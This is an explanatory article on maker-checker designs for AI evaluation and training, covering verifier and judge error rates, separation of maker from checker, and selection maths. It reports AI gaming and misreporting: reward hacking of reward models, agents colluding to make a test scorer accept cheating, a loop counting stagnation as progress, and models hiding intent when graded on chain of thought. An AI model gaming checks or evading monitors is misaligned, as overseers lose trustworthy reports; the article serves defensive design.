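# Maker-checker architectures for AI evaluation and training

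## What makers and checkers are, and how a checker's errors are counted

A maker-checker architecture is a way of building, testing or training an AI system in which one component, the maker, produces an output and another, the checker, decides whether it passes. Both names come from banking. The maker is a language model or an agent, which is a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools. The checker may be an ordinary program, another language model or a person.

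Under the banking rule, whoever creates a payment may not also approve it. Kayhan (2024) describes the two roles in *Why Dual Approval Matters*, an article for Citigroup's business customers. The maker enters the request, and the checker examines it and releases the money. The rule guards against mistakes, such as a wrong digit in an account number, and against fraud, whether by outsiders who trick an employee with a false email or log in with a stolen password, or by employees who steal. Anyone attempting fraud has to get past a second person, and Kayhan expects this to deter some dishonest staff from trying. Bank supervisors ask for something similar. In *Segregation of Functions* (2019), the Saudi central bank, SAMA, told bank branches to ensure that no single person had unrestricted authority to initiate a transaction, bind the branch, make the payment and account for it.

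A checker has to look closely to catch a mistake, but to stop a fraud, it matters at least as much that the checker is someone other than the maker, with a separate login and no share in the proceeds.

Software developers have adopted the vocabulary and part of the rule. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns*, a guide to building multi-agent systems, defines the maker-checker loop as a kind of group chat, in which agents write into a shared thread and a chat manager decides who goes next. The maker creates or proposes something, the checker criticises it and sends it back, and the maker revises it. They repeat this in fixed turns. Elsewhere Microsoft describes the pattern more loosely, as agents that "debate and validate outputs together". A bank's checker can stop a payment by refusing it, but the checker in Microsoft's loop supplies criticism, and something else has to decide when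 the work is good enough. Microsoft advises against using group chat when the chat manager has no objective way to tell whether the task is complete.

People can use a checker's verdict to send work back for revision, to score a model on a benchmark, or to reward the maker during training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. People compare models by the percentage of answers that pass, and the maker doesn't learn from the verdicts as it does in training.

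In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output gets a numerical score called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. If a checker assigns the reward, the model learns to produce more of the outputs the checker passes, whether or not they are correct.

The same error therefore has different consequences in each setting. When a checker in a revision loop wrongly passes a contract, one bad contract gets out. On a benchmark, the same error changes a score by a fraction of a point. In training, it can teach the maker to keep repeating the flaw that the checker missed.

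### A short history, 2021 to 2025

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes an early case of this separation. The team, at OpenAI, used GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They trained one model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions for each training problem, and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then used those marks to train a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier ranked highest. This is selection, which is closely related to revision. Nothing goes back to the maker, but the user sees only the solution the checker ranked highest. Adding the verifier improved results about as much as making the model thirty times larger would have.

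Cobbe and colleagues argued that a second model can help, even when it is no larger than the first, because verifying a solution is simpler than producing one. Their experiments suggest a more modest explanation. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and the researchers suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics. Generating more candidates helped only up to about 400 solutions per problem. Performance then began to fall, which they attributed to the risk that a longer search finds wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

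Unlike school arithmetic, a travel post about Hawaii has no answer key, and no simple program can grade it. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) set models this task, among others, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and tried GPT-4 as the grader. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers to 80 questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human grader 85% of the time, and human graders agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

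Zheng and colleagues also ran a small test of whether GPT-4 catches errors, which is different from whether it agrees with people about which answer is better. They gave it ten mathematics questions with the candidate answers in both orders. In 14 of 20 trials it called a wrong answer correct, sometimes on elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to work out its own solution before grading cut the failures to 6, and in many cases it then repeated the exact mistake in the answer it was grading. Failures were lowest, at 3, when the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem without seeing the candidate answers and then put that solution into the grading prompt. Ten questions is a very small sample, but a fall from 14 failures to 3 is hard to attribute to chance.

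A language model used as a checker is now commonly called a judge. *FairJudge* (2026) traces how the use of judges spread from benchmarks to training on human preferences, and to models trained specifically for judging, such as JudgeLM and Prometheus.

Training then went back to using programs as checkers. The standard method had been to train a reward model, a network that predicts which output people would prefer, and to use its predictions as the reward. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, replaced the reward model with a verification function, a program that gives a fixed reward (10 in their case) if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. They called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and acknowledged that others had already done it for mathematics alone. Half of their roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems, where the program compares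 the model's final answer with a stored reference answer that the designers take to be right. The rest were instructions with constraints that code can test. The gains were modest. The smallest model's score on GSM8K rose from 84.3 to 87.6, and the next size up stayed at 93.5.

Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported a much larger effect. The Chinese company trained R1-Zero with programs as the only checkers. These programs compared final answers in mathematics, ran test cases on code, and confirmed that the model had put its reasoning inside the required tags. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which the model raises the checker's score without doing what the designers wanted to measure. The later R1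 model did train on reward models for qualities such as helpfulness, which no program can test, but its final stage used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write that most open reasoning models now depend on rewards of this kind. They complain that developers have too often treated the checker as exact.

### Two ways to be wrong

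A checker makes a false accept when it passes a wrong output and a false reject when it fails a correct one. Research papers usually call these errors false positives and false negatives.

A false accept at Citigroup in April 2024 led the bank to credit a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of the intended $280, Fortune (2025) reported, citing the Financial Times. A payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed it 90 minutes after the transaction was posted. No money left the bank, and according to an earlier Fortune (2025) report, Citigroup said a payment that large could not have gone out anyway.

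False rejects get less attention. Lambert and colleagues found that models often solved a competition problem but wrote the answer in an unexpected format, so the program could not find it. When the researchers let the program look for the answer in three ways, the same models' reported scores sometimes rose by up to 10 points.

Counting such errors requires a batch of outputs and a person or system that can identify which are right. For example, a batch might contain 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are right.

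| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 540 | 60 (false rejects) | 600 |
| Wrong outputs | 40 (false accepts) | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are right (540 of 580, or 93.1%). Recall is the share of right outputs that the checker accepts (540 of 600, or 90%). The false-reject rate is the share of right outputs that the checker rejects (60 of 600, or 10%). The false-accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts (40 of 400, or 10%). It is easy to confuse with the share of accepted outputs that are wrong (40 of 580, or 6.9%).

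Discrimination, written J, is recall minus the false-accept rate:

J = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80

Statisticians call J Youden's index. Gupta and Joshi write it equivalently as 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If the checker gives a reward of 1 for every output it accepts and 0 for every output it rejects, a right output receives 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.10. J is the difference between these averages, which is why it appears in analyses of how fast a model learns from an imperfect checker. J is 0 for a checker that tosses a coin and also for one that accepts everything, even though the latter has 100% recall and, on this batch, 60% precision. When J is below 0, the checker accepts a larger share of wrong outputs than of right ones.

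Precision is the more intuitive number, but it depends on the maker as well as on the checker. Give the same checker a weaker maker, with 100 right outputs in 1,000, and it accepts 90 right outputs and 90 wrong ones. Precision has dropped to 50% while J is still 0.80. (This assumes that the two error rates stay put when the maker changes, and in practice they may not.)

The pass rate is an even worse guide, because false accepts and false rejects can largely cancel out. In the table, the checker passes 58% of the outputs and the true figure is 60%, so a benchmark that relied on this checker would look almost perfectly accurate even though 100 of its 1,000 verdicts were wrong.

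J has a weakness too, since it gives the two error rates equal weight. Rates that Gupta and Joshi collected show how much this can hide. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one study found that a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. In the same study, a language-model checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a J of about 0.50. In another study, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Its J of 0.59 is only a little above the language-model checker's, but anyone mainly concerned about accepting wrong answers would clearly prefer it to that checker. The comparison is loose, because researchers made the wrong answers in the AceMath test by corrupting answers. Still, a report on a checker should give both error rates rather than a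 single figure.

Both rates also depend on what counts as right. Cobbe and colleagues marked solutions by the final answer and conceded that some reached it through flawed reasoning. Accepting such a solution is no error if the aim is a correct number, but Gupta and Joshi point out that it is a false accept if the aim is valid reasoning. The same checker then has more false accepts on the same outputs.

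The banking analogy is weaker when the maker and checker are copies of one model. Two clerks have different educations, pay attention separately and each have a job to lose, yet two people at Citigroup still missed the same $81 trillion error. Copies of a model have the same parameters from the same training, so whatever led the maker to a wrong answer may well make that answer look right to the checker. Suppose a second checker with the error rates in the table reviews the 40 wrong outputs that the first one accepted. It will pass about 4 of them if its errors are independent of the first checker's, but all 40 if it is a copy that errs on the same outputs. Using different models helps less than one might hope, since nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones, according to a measurement that Gupta and Joshi cite.

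## What has to be separated: role, context, evidence, access and authority

A bank that puts a second clerk on a payment gets several kinds of separation at once. The second clerk has a different job from the first, hasn't spent the morning deciding that the payment is fine, can look up the invoice herself, has her own login, and holds the power to release the money. Two language-model agents have only as much of this as their developer builds in, and it is easy to build one kind of separation and miss the others. There are five:

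- Role: one component makes the output and another judges it.
- Context: the checker starts fresh, without the reasoning that led the maker to its output.
- Evidence: the checker gathers its own facts and doesn't rely on the maker's account of them.
- Access: the maker can neither read nor alter the checker.
- Authority: only the checker can declare the work done.

### A separate role: Anthropic's harness

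In March 2026 Anthropic published an engineer's account of building a harness, meaning the prompts and code that surround a model and organise its work. The engineer wanted Claude, Anthropic's model, to build whole web applications in sessions of several hours. When asked to grade its own work, Claude praised it confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst on matters of taste, such as page design. The engineer therefore divided the job among three agents: a planner, a maker (which Anthropic calls the generator) and a checker (the evaluator).

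The main test was a one-sentence request for a program with which people could make retro video games. The work went as follows:

1. The planner expanded the sentence into a specification with 16 features, spread over ten stages called sprints. It left out technical detail on purpose, since a mistake there would have carried over into everything built on it.
2. Before each sprint, the maker proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The checker reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a contract that defined "done". The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria.
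3. The maker wrote the code, looked over its own work and handed it on.
4. The checker opened the running application through Playwright, a tool that lets a program click and type in a browser as a user would. It tested the screens, the server behind them and the database against the contract.
5. The checker graded the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each grade had a hard threshold. One grade below its threshold failed the whole sprint, and the maker received a detailed report of what had gone wrong.

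A single agent given the same request produced a program that looked right at first, but the characters in its games did not respond to any input. The harness produced games that the engineer could play, although one level had a wall too high to jump. The harness also cost more than 20 times as much to run.

In early runs, the checker found real bugs, reasoned that they were minor, and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially and missed subtler faults. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its prompt to correct them. It took several rounds of this before the grading became reasonable, and even then the checker missed bugs in deeply nested features.

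Giving the judging to a second agent therefore did not eliminate the leniency, which is unsurprising if models tend to favour text like their own. But the engineer found it far easier to make a separate checker sceptical than to make a maker critical of its own output.

This is one developer's account, not a controlled experiment. The harness differed from the single agent in its planner, contracts, checker and budget at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the checker. A fairer comparison would have given a single agent 20 times the budget, or had a person pick the best of 20 single-agent attempts. The logs do support the narrower claim that the checker found specific bugs the maker had left behind.

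### A fresh context

Microsoft's maker-checker loop separates the roles but not the context, since the checker reads any arguments the maker has made for its own work in the shared thread. Microsoft counts the single thread as an advantage because people can follow and audit the whole exchange. The drawback is anchoring, because a judge that has just read a confident argument for a conclusion is more likely to reach the same conclusion. This fits the small mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 accepted the fewest wrong answers when it had solved the problem before seeing anyone else's solution.

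*AutoResearch* (2026), from EvoMap's Infinite Evolution Lab, describes a system that separates a critic's context from that of the agents whose work it checks. The agents propose scientific ideas, run experiments and report conclusions. The critic then judges whether a result holds using the hypothesis, the research plan, the experimental files and the criteria, without seeing the reasoning of the agent that produced the result.

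There is little evidence that giving the critic a fresh context helps. On an image-retrieval task, the developers confirmed 5 problems in their own system's work and between 11 and 27 in that of competing systems. But they did the audit themselves, and the systems differ in far more than what the critic reads. The best argument for a fresh context is probably that it takes so little work, since a developer only has to start a new session and choose what to pass on. That choice needs some care, because a critic that receives the maker's summary of the results instead of the result files also receives much of the maker's reasoning.

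### Evidence the checker gathers itself

A fresh critic can still judge only what it can observe. Anthropic's checker used the application it was grading, so it could discover that a button did nothing. In a later run, the harness built a program for composing music, and the checker found that the record button switched on and off without capturing sound and that users could not drag clips along the timeline. Because Claude cannot hear, the checker was less useful for judging whether the music was good.

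Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, directly tested how much depends on what the checker can see. An agent edited a website's signup pages to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator calculated the probability of signing up from four features of the pages: whether they had a clear button to press, how much data they loaded, how many steps signing up took, and how long the text was. It then counted the signups in a fixed group of simulated visitors. In each of six cycles, the agent proposed a change and a gate decided whether to keep or undo it.

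Park and Choi used the same agent with different gates for deciding which of its changes to keep. In one version, the gate accepted the agent's own claim of an improvement. In another, a stronger model acted as judge. It read the complete files, the exact edits and its own past verdicts, and was told to reject by default and warned that decorative additions can hurt signups. In the last version, which they call out-of-band, the gate kept a change only if the simulator's count went up. They ran each version three times, starting from an average of 33.3 signups.

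| Who decides | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Signups at the best point | Signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model reading the files | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 0% (by design) | 100% (by design) | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups did not rise in 56% of them. In one run, signups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles while the agent removed unnecessary steps and wrote a clear headline. The agent then added testimonials and other standard marketing touches, each of which lowered signups by a few, and the total fell to 91. The agent itself decided whether to keep each change, and it kept all six.

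The judge was only slightly better than the agent's own approval, with a discrimination, J, of about 0.23 (0.63 − 0.40) compared with 0. The reported rates work out to 11 correct verdicts in 18, where coin flips would average 9. As Park and Choi point out, the out-of-band gate's perfect record is not a finding, because the simulator's count served as both the gate and the standard of truth.

An obvious objection is that the test was unfair to the judge, because Park and Choi designed the simulator and nothing in the website's files reveals how much weight it gives to a long text or a heavy page. They reply that the same is true of real websites, and cite reports that around two-thirds of the ideas experts find plausible fail to help, or do harm, when companies test them on users. That reasonably defends the direction of the result, but they concede that its size depends on the weights they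 chose. They also changed their definition of a wrongly accepted change after registering it. The original definition counted only changes with exactly no effect. Under that definition, none of the three gates made a mistake, because every bad change the first two accepted did harm.

The control task makes the result more convincing. The agent received a specification that anyone could verify by reading the files: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. On this task the same judge accepted no unhelpful changes, while half the changes that the agent approved for itself achieved nothing. A fresh context doesn't help a checker that lacks the material it needs. In an earlier version of the experiment, 17% of the changes the judge accepted achieved nothing, because the software cut off part of its input and did not show it the edits.

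For real services, Park and Choi recommend a checker that runs as a separate process and ignores the agent's transcript, the record of what the agent wrote and did. It reads databases, version history, web analytics and logs that nobody can overwrite. Their evidence for this fuller design is a single uncontrolled case. A company ran an agent loop for six weeks to grow a consumer website and let the loop judge its own cycles by whether they had produced a new analysis. The loop accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. After an out-of-band checker began to require results, the loop switched from analysing to shipping in the next few cycles.

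Measuring outcomes directly does not help if the checker measures the wrong one. In one cycle of the experiment, the agent removed the email confirmation step for new users. Signups rose, and the simulator counted this as an improvement. The judge had rejected the change because it would only inflate the number of unverified accounts, and most website owners would probably have rejected it too.

Developers also have reason to withhold one kind of evidence from a checker, the chain of thought in which a reasoning model works through a task before it answers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, gives early guidelines for training such models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of these is that automated graders should not see the chain of thought, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring.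 *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the reasoning may reveal things that training penalises in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. If the grader also reads the reasoning, a model can earn more reward by making its reasoning look innocent while it goes on cheating, and the chain of thought then no longer reveals the cheating. A separate monitor can still read the chain of thought, provided that the monitor's verdict does not feed into the reward.

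Anthropic has broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function for Anthropic's Mythos model. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

### Keeping the maker away from the checker

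Park and Choi tested the separation between their agent and simulator. They put the two in separate containers on two networks with no route between them, and stored a secret string on the simulator's side. Before every run, a trusted machine fetched the string to prove that the simulator was live. The agent's side then tried to fetch it using the simulator's exact address, and had to fail. The agent's side also had to be unable to open the simulator's records from its own file system. In every cycle, software searched the agent's output for the string and would have halted the experiment if it had found it, but the string never appeared. A similar test in the other direction might have caught Anthropic's error much sooner.

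Developers have good reason to take this trouble. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated a July 2026 security incident at OpenAI with two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He reported that OpenAI's agents had worked together for days to get a test's scorer to accept cheating (Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

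Even with the network blocked, a maker could try to influence the verdict by writing text in the files the judge has to read. Feedback also leaks information. The out-of-band gate reported how many signups each change had gained or lost, and over a long enough run an agent could work out the simulator's formula from those numbers. Park and Choi therefore tried a version that returned only "accepted" or "rejected". Final signups averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the numbers. Three runs are too few to show that the numbers don't help the agent, but they suggest that a checker's measurements can be withheld with little loss in signups.

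The maker can know the grading standard without having access to the checker. In earlier experiments with page design, Anthropic's engineer put the same four grading criteria into the prompts of both the maker and the checker, and the first drafts improved before the checker had given any feedback. The wording also had unplanned effects. A phrase describing the best designs as "museum quality" pushed the pages toward a particular look. For a subjective task, sharing the criteria is often worth these side effects, since the maker can hardly aim at a standard it has never seen. But when the checker relies on stored answers or hidden tests, showing them to the maker would defeat the purpose of the check.

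### Authority to say the work is done

A checker with a separate role, context, evidence and access can still be ignored if it has no authority. In Microsoft's loop, the checker's objection is only another message in the thread. In the website case, the loop itself determined whether each cycle counted as progress. When its agents found that the business was stagnating, they recorded this as a new analysis, which the loop accepted as progress.

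*AutoResearch* writes the opposite arrangement down as a rule:

Accept(c) ⇒ V(c, E, Γ) = PASS

Here c is a research claim, E is the evidence for it, Γ (gamma) is the list of criteria, and V is the independent checker's verdict. The system may accept a claim only if the verdict is a pass. A verdict of "partial" or "fail" sends the work back for diagnosis, revision or another run, and the agents that produced the claim cannot bypass it. Park and Choi's gate is stricter, since it undoes a rejected change and makes the agent start again from the last accepted version.

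Anthropic's hard thresholds gave its checker similar power over each sprint, but the maker helped write the contract. If the two agents agree on weak tests, weak work will pass even strict thresholds, so the checker must have authority over the definition of "done" as well as the verdict.

Designers also have to decide what happens if the checker never approves the work. Microsoft warns that conversations among agents can go on forever, and suggests limiting each conversation to three agents or fewer. The simplest remedy is to cap the number of rounds. Park and Choi allowed six cycles, and Anthropic's engineer ran 5 to 15 rounds on each page design, which took up to four hours.

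A cap also guards against something less obvious. Every round gives a wrong output another chance to slip past. If a checker wrongly accepts a share f of bad outputs, and its errors in different rounds are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one bad output in n rounds is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 10%, this comes to 41% after 5 rounds and 79% after 15. These figures assume that the maker never improves. That is too pessimistic for most loops, but it does describe the loops that use up all their rounds, because in those the maker is stuck.

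A loop that reaches its cap should report "not accepted". Returning the latest attempt as though it were finished gives the authority to accept work back to the maker. If the loop has to return something, it should return the best version it has accepted, because the latest attempt may be worse. Anthropic's engineer regularly preferred a design from the middle of a run to the final one, and in Park and Choi's experiment two of the three gates finished below their own best point.

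*AutoResearch* also lets its agents decide after each result whether to continue, revise, scale up or stop, and a project can end with its hypothesis supported, falsified or undecided. The option to stop matters because a checker that can only approve or ask for revision will lead agents to keep pursuing a hopeless idea until the money runs out.

### What a checker costs, and when one agent is enough

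Once the harness worked, Anthropic's engineer tried to make it simpler and cheaper. Cutting it back radically made the results worse, and it was hard to tell which part had mattered, so the engineer then removed one component at a time. Meanwhile, Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.6, which gave a further reason to simplify. The new model didn't need sprints, so the engineer removed them and moved the checker to the end of the build instead of having it grade every stage. The engineer kept the planner because the maker attempted too little without it. The music program took about four hours and $124 with this simpler harness.

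The checker was now unnecessary for tasks the new model could do reliably alone, but it was still worth using for the parts of a build at the edge of the model's ability.

Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the maker's output is wrong with probability p, the checker catches a share d of wrong outputs, a wrong output that gets out costs L, and a check costs C. The check then gains, on average,

p × d × L − C

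Suppose a checker catches 90% of errors, each check costs $50, and each error that escapes costs $500. If the maker is wrong 40% of the time, each check gains $130 on average. If a better maker is wrong 5% of the time, each check loses $27.50 on average, even though the checker is just as good. The true balance is a little worse because the formula leaves out false rejects, which become more common as more of the maker's outputs are right. Checking is still worthwhile if the loss from an escaped error is large enough, which is why a bank still uses a second clerk for payments that the first clerk almost always gets right.

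The case for a single agent is therefore strong when tasks are easy for the model and mistakes do little harm. Microsoft advises against chaining agents when there are only a few stages and one agent can handle them. Park and Choi write that an out-of-band checker isn't worth building for short or one-off jobs, or where the transcript shows whether the work is complete. Such a checker takes effort to build and keep running, and a developer can't simply copy it from one service to the next because every service has its own measure of success.

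A system with a single agent can still have a checker. If the task is to make a program compile or to fill in every field of a form, ordinary code outside the agent's control can determine with very little compute whether the agent succeeded, and that result can be final.

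## When a checker's verdict carries information

Code can establish whether a program compiles, but not whether a summary of a contract is accurate, and for that kind of work developers often bring in a second model. The usual argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Checking an output is easier than making it.
2. The checker errs on different cases from the maker.
3. Therefore, an output that the checker has approved is more likely to be right than one that nobody has checked.

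Read literally, the conclusion is very weak, because it holds whenever the checker accepts right outputs even slightly more often than wrong ones. Developers usually want to know whether approval makes an output reliable enough to use, and that depends on how much more often the checker accepts right outputs.

### What an approval is worth

Let p be the share of the maker's outputs that are right, a the share of right outputs that the checker accepts, and b the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. For an output to be both right and accepted, the maker has to get it right and the checker then has to pass it, which happens with probability pa. The checker receives a wrong output and passes it with probability (1 − p)b. Among all the outputs that the checker accepts, the share that is right is therefore

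pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

This is precision again, written to show how it depends on both the maker and the checker. Suppose the maker succeeds 20% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones. The share of accepted outputs that are right is then 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, up from 0.20 before the check.

The same result is easier to use in the form of odds, the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones:

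odds after approval = odds before approval × a/b

In the example, a/b is 9, so approval raises the odds from 1:4 to 9:4. Halving b doubles the odds, while raising a from 0.9 to 1.0 improves them by only 11%. False accepts are therefore the main concern for anyone relying on approvals. If a and b are equal, approval doesn't change the odds, however thorough the checker's written reasons are.

Both a and b depend on the checker, the task, and whose work the checker is reading. If checking is easier than making, a should be high and b low in general. If the checker errs on different cases from the maker, b should stay low on this particular maker's mistakes.

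### Is checking easier than making?

Many puzzles are easier to check than to solve. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some trial and error, but multiplying 89 by 97 takes a moment. The proposed answer contains everything needed to test it, and the test is a different and shorter procedure than the search. Someone who had found the wrong factors would be very unlikely to make a matching mistake in the multiplication. Such puzzles therefore satisfy both premises, which may be why they make the argument look so good.

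A long proof written in ordinary prose is harder to check. Reading it is usually faster than discovering it, but one false step is enough to invalidate it, so the reader has to check every step. A reader who judges each step correctly 99% of the time will judge all the steps of a 200-step proof correctly only about 13% of the time. Some errors are also omissions. If the proof leaves out a case, the checker has to think of it, which was part of the maker's job.

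Checking an essay may be easier than writing one only in the sense that reading is quicker. A checker can read in five minutes what took a day to write, but confirming a factual claim can take as long as the original research, and there is no separate procedure for testing whether an argument is persuasive. The checker has to form an opinion, as the writer did, and careful readers will often disagree.

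Checking an answer about an image can require the same work as producing it. The solution of an equation can be checked by substituting it back in, but a checker who wants to know whether an X-ray shows fluid around the left lung has to look for the fluid, just as the maker did. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to explain why models are so bad at checking their own answers about medical images.

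Even on mathematics problems, language models often don't use the shorter procedure. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions without a reference answer, and found that the judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. This loses most of the advantage that checking was supposed to have, though it works well when the judge can solve the problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges in this study rejected 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39.1% of the false rejections they examined on hard problems.

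### Stronger makers are harder to check

Problem difficulty mainly affected whether judges recognised right answers, while their ability to catch wrong ones depended on which model had made them. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak maker, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. In the formula, this raises b, the share of wrong answers accepted, from 0.32 to 0.83. The share of right answers accepted was mostly above 0.7 across all pairs of models and approached 1 for the strongest makers.

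The table gives the share of accepted outputs that are right for a checker that accepts 90% of right outputs.

| Maker's success rate (p) | b = 0.10 | b = 0.32 (weak maker) | b = 0.83 (strong maker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 41% | 21% |
| 50% | 90% | 74% | 52% |
| 80% | 97% | 92% | 81% |

A weak maker will usually be near the top of this table and a strong one near the bottom. If the weak maker is right half the time, approval raises the probability that its output is right from 50% to 74%. If the strong maker is right 80% of the time, approval raises it to only 81%, and even a judge that accepted every right answer would raise it to only 83%. The strong maker's approved work is still more reliable than the weak maker's, but very little of that reliability comes from the check.

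The judge's rejections are no more reliable. If the strong maker is right 80% of the time and the judge rejects 10% of its correct outputs, 70% of the outputs the judge rejects are correct. A developer who sent all the rejected outputs back for revision would mostly be asking the maker to change correct work.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kinds of mistakes that models make. Weak makers contradict themselves or get the arithmetic wrong, and a judge can see this in the solution. Strong makers tend to go wrong early, for instance by overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from there. The researchers had another language model label the errors in many wrong solutions, and found that contradictions and arithmetic errors became rarer as makers got stronger. This evidence is somewhat indirect because a model did the labelling, but it fits the individual cases they examined.

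When the maker was strong, it made little difference whether the judge was GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. Neither helped much, since filtering out the answers they rejected raised the strong makers' pass rate by at most 10 percentage points.

A developer can sometimes save money by using a smaller maker. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. These figures come from 181 fairly easy mathematics problems and are dated, because makers and judges have both improved a great deal since. But the pattern held in all three subject areas that the researchers tried, and also for reasoning models.

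### Choosing among many outputs

When one approval is only weak evidence that an output is right, a developer might have the maker try a thousand times and keep an output that passes. If the checker only gives a yes or no, more attempts make it more likely that something passes, but on a given problem they don't change the probability that a passing output is right. With p at 20% and a/b at 9, that probability is 69% whether the maker tries ten times or ten thousand.

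A checker that gives a score lets the developer choose the threshold an output must reach to pass. A stricter threshold lowers both a and b. Plotting a against b for every possible threshold gives the checker's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. With a thousand outputs to choose from, the developer can set an extremely strict threshold, because rejecting most of the right outputs does no harm as long as one passes. Then only the ratio a/b at the strictest thresholds matters, which is the slope of the curve where b is close to zero.

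Gupta and Joshi summarise a result known as ROC-n-reroll, in which Dorner and colleagues proved that this corner of the curve caps the accuracy an imperfect checker can reach. An experiment with few samples can't reveal the cap, because it uses a different part of the curve. Two checkers might both have an a of 0.9 and a b of 0.1 at an ordinary threshold. If a/b stays at 9 for the first checker as the threshold rises but climbs to 50 for the second, the first can never exceed 69% accuracy on this maker's work, while the second can reach 93%. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) relates the shortfall to the maker's coverage as well as to the ROC curve, since a checker can't select a right answer that the maker never produces.

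In practice, small experiments can be more informative than this suggests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) forecasts the accuracy of selection with up to 8,192 samples. Starting from a pilot of 32 samples and a simulated checker, its forecasts missed by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for the usual method of extending a curve. A simulated checker probably behaves more regularly than a real one, and the advantage was much smaller (2.1 points against 2.8) when the checker was a real set of programming tests. When the task was to pick the software patch that a model scored highest, the forecasts were worse than those from the usual method.

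When wrong outputs do damage, extra attempts can make the results worse. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes a calculation for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with a penalty for each wrong program that passes. Even when computing was free, the expected value peaked at three or fewer attempts. This can happen because easy tasks produce a passing program within the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to tasks that the model can hardly do. By the selection formula, if the model succeeds 1% of the time, the checker from the earlier example accepts 11 wrong programs for every right one.

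### Errors in the same places

So far, b has been measured over all wrong outputs. A checker with a low b overall may still have a high b on a particular maker's mistakes, especially if the maker and checker are the same model.

Suppose two checkers each miss a share q of wrong outputs, and their misses have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide). The share that both miss is

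q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second checker then catches only 45% of the errors that got past the first, even though it catches 90% of errors overall.

Jin and colleagues measured how often models accept their own mistakes. Six models answered questions about medical images from five datasets, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. To test whether the models were just lenient, the researchers then had each one judge the wrong answers of all six, without revealing who had written them. Each model was more likely to accept its own errors than the others' errors, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each judge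 was and how believable each maker's errors were. At those odds, a model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

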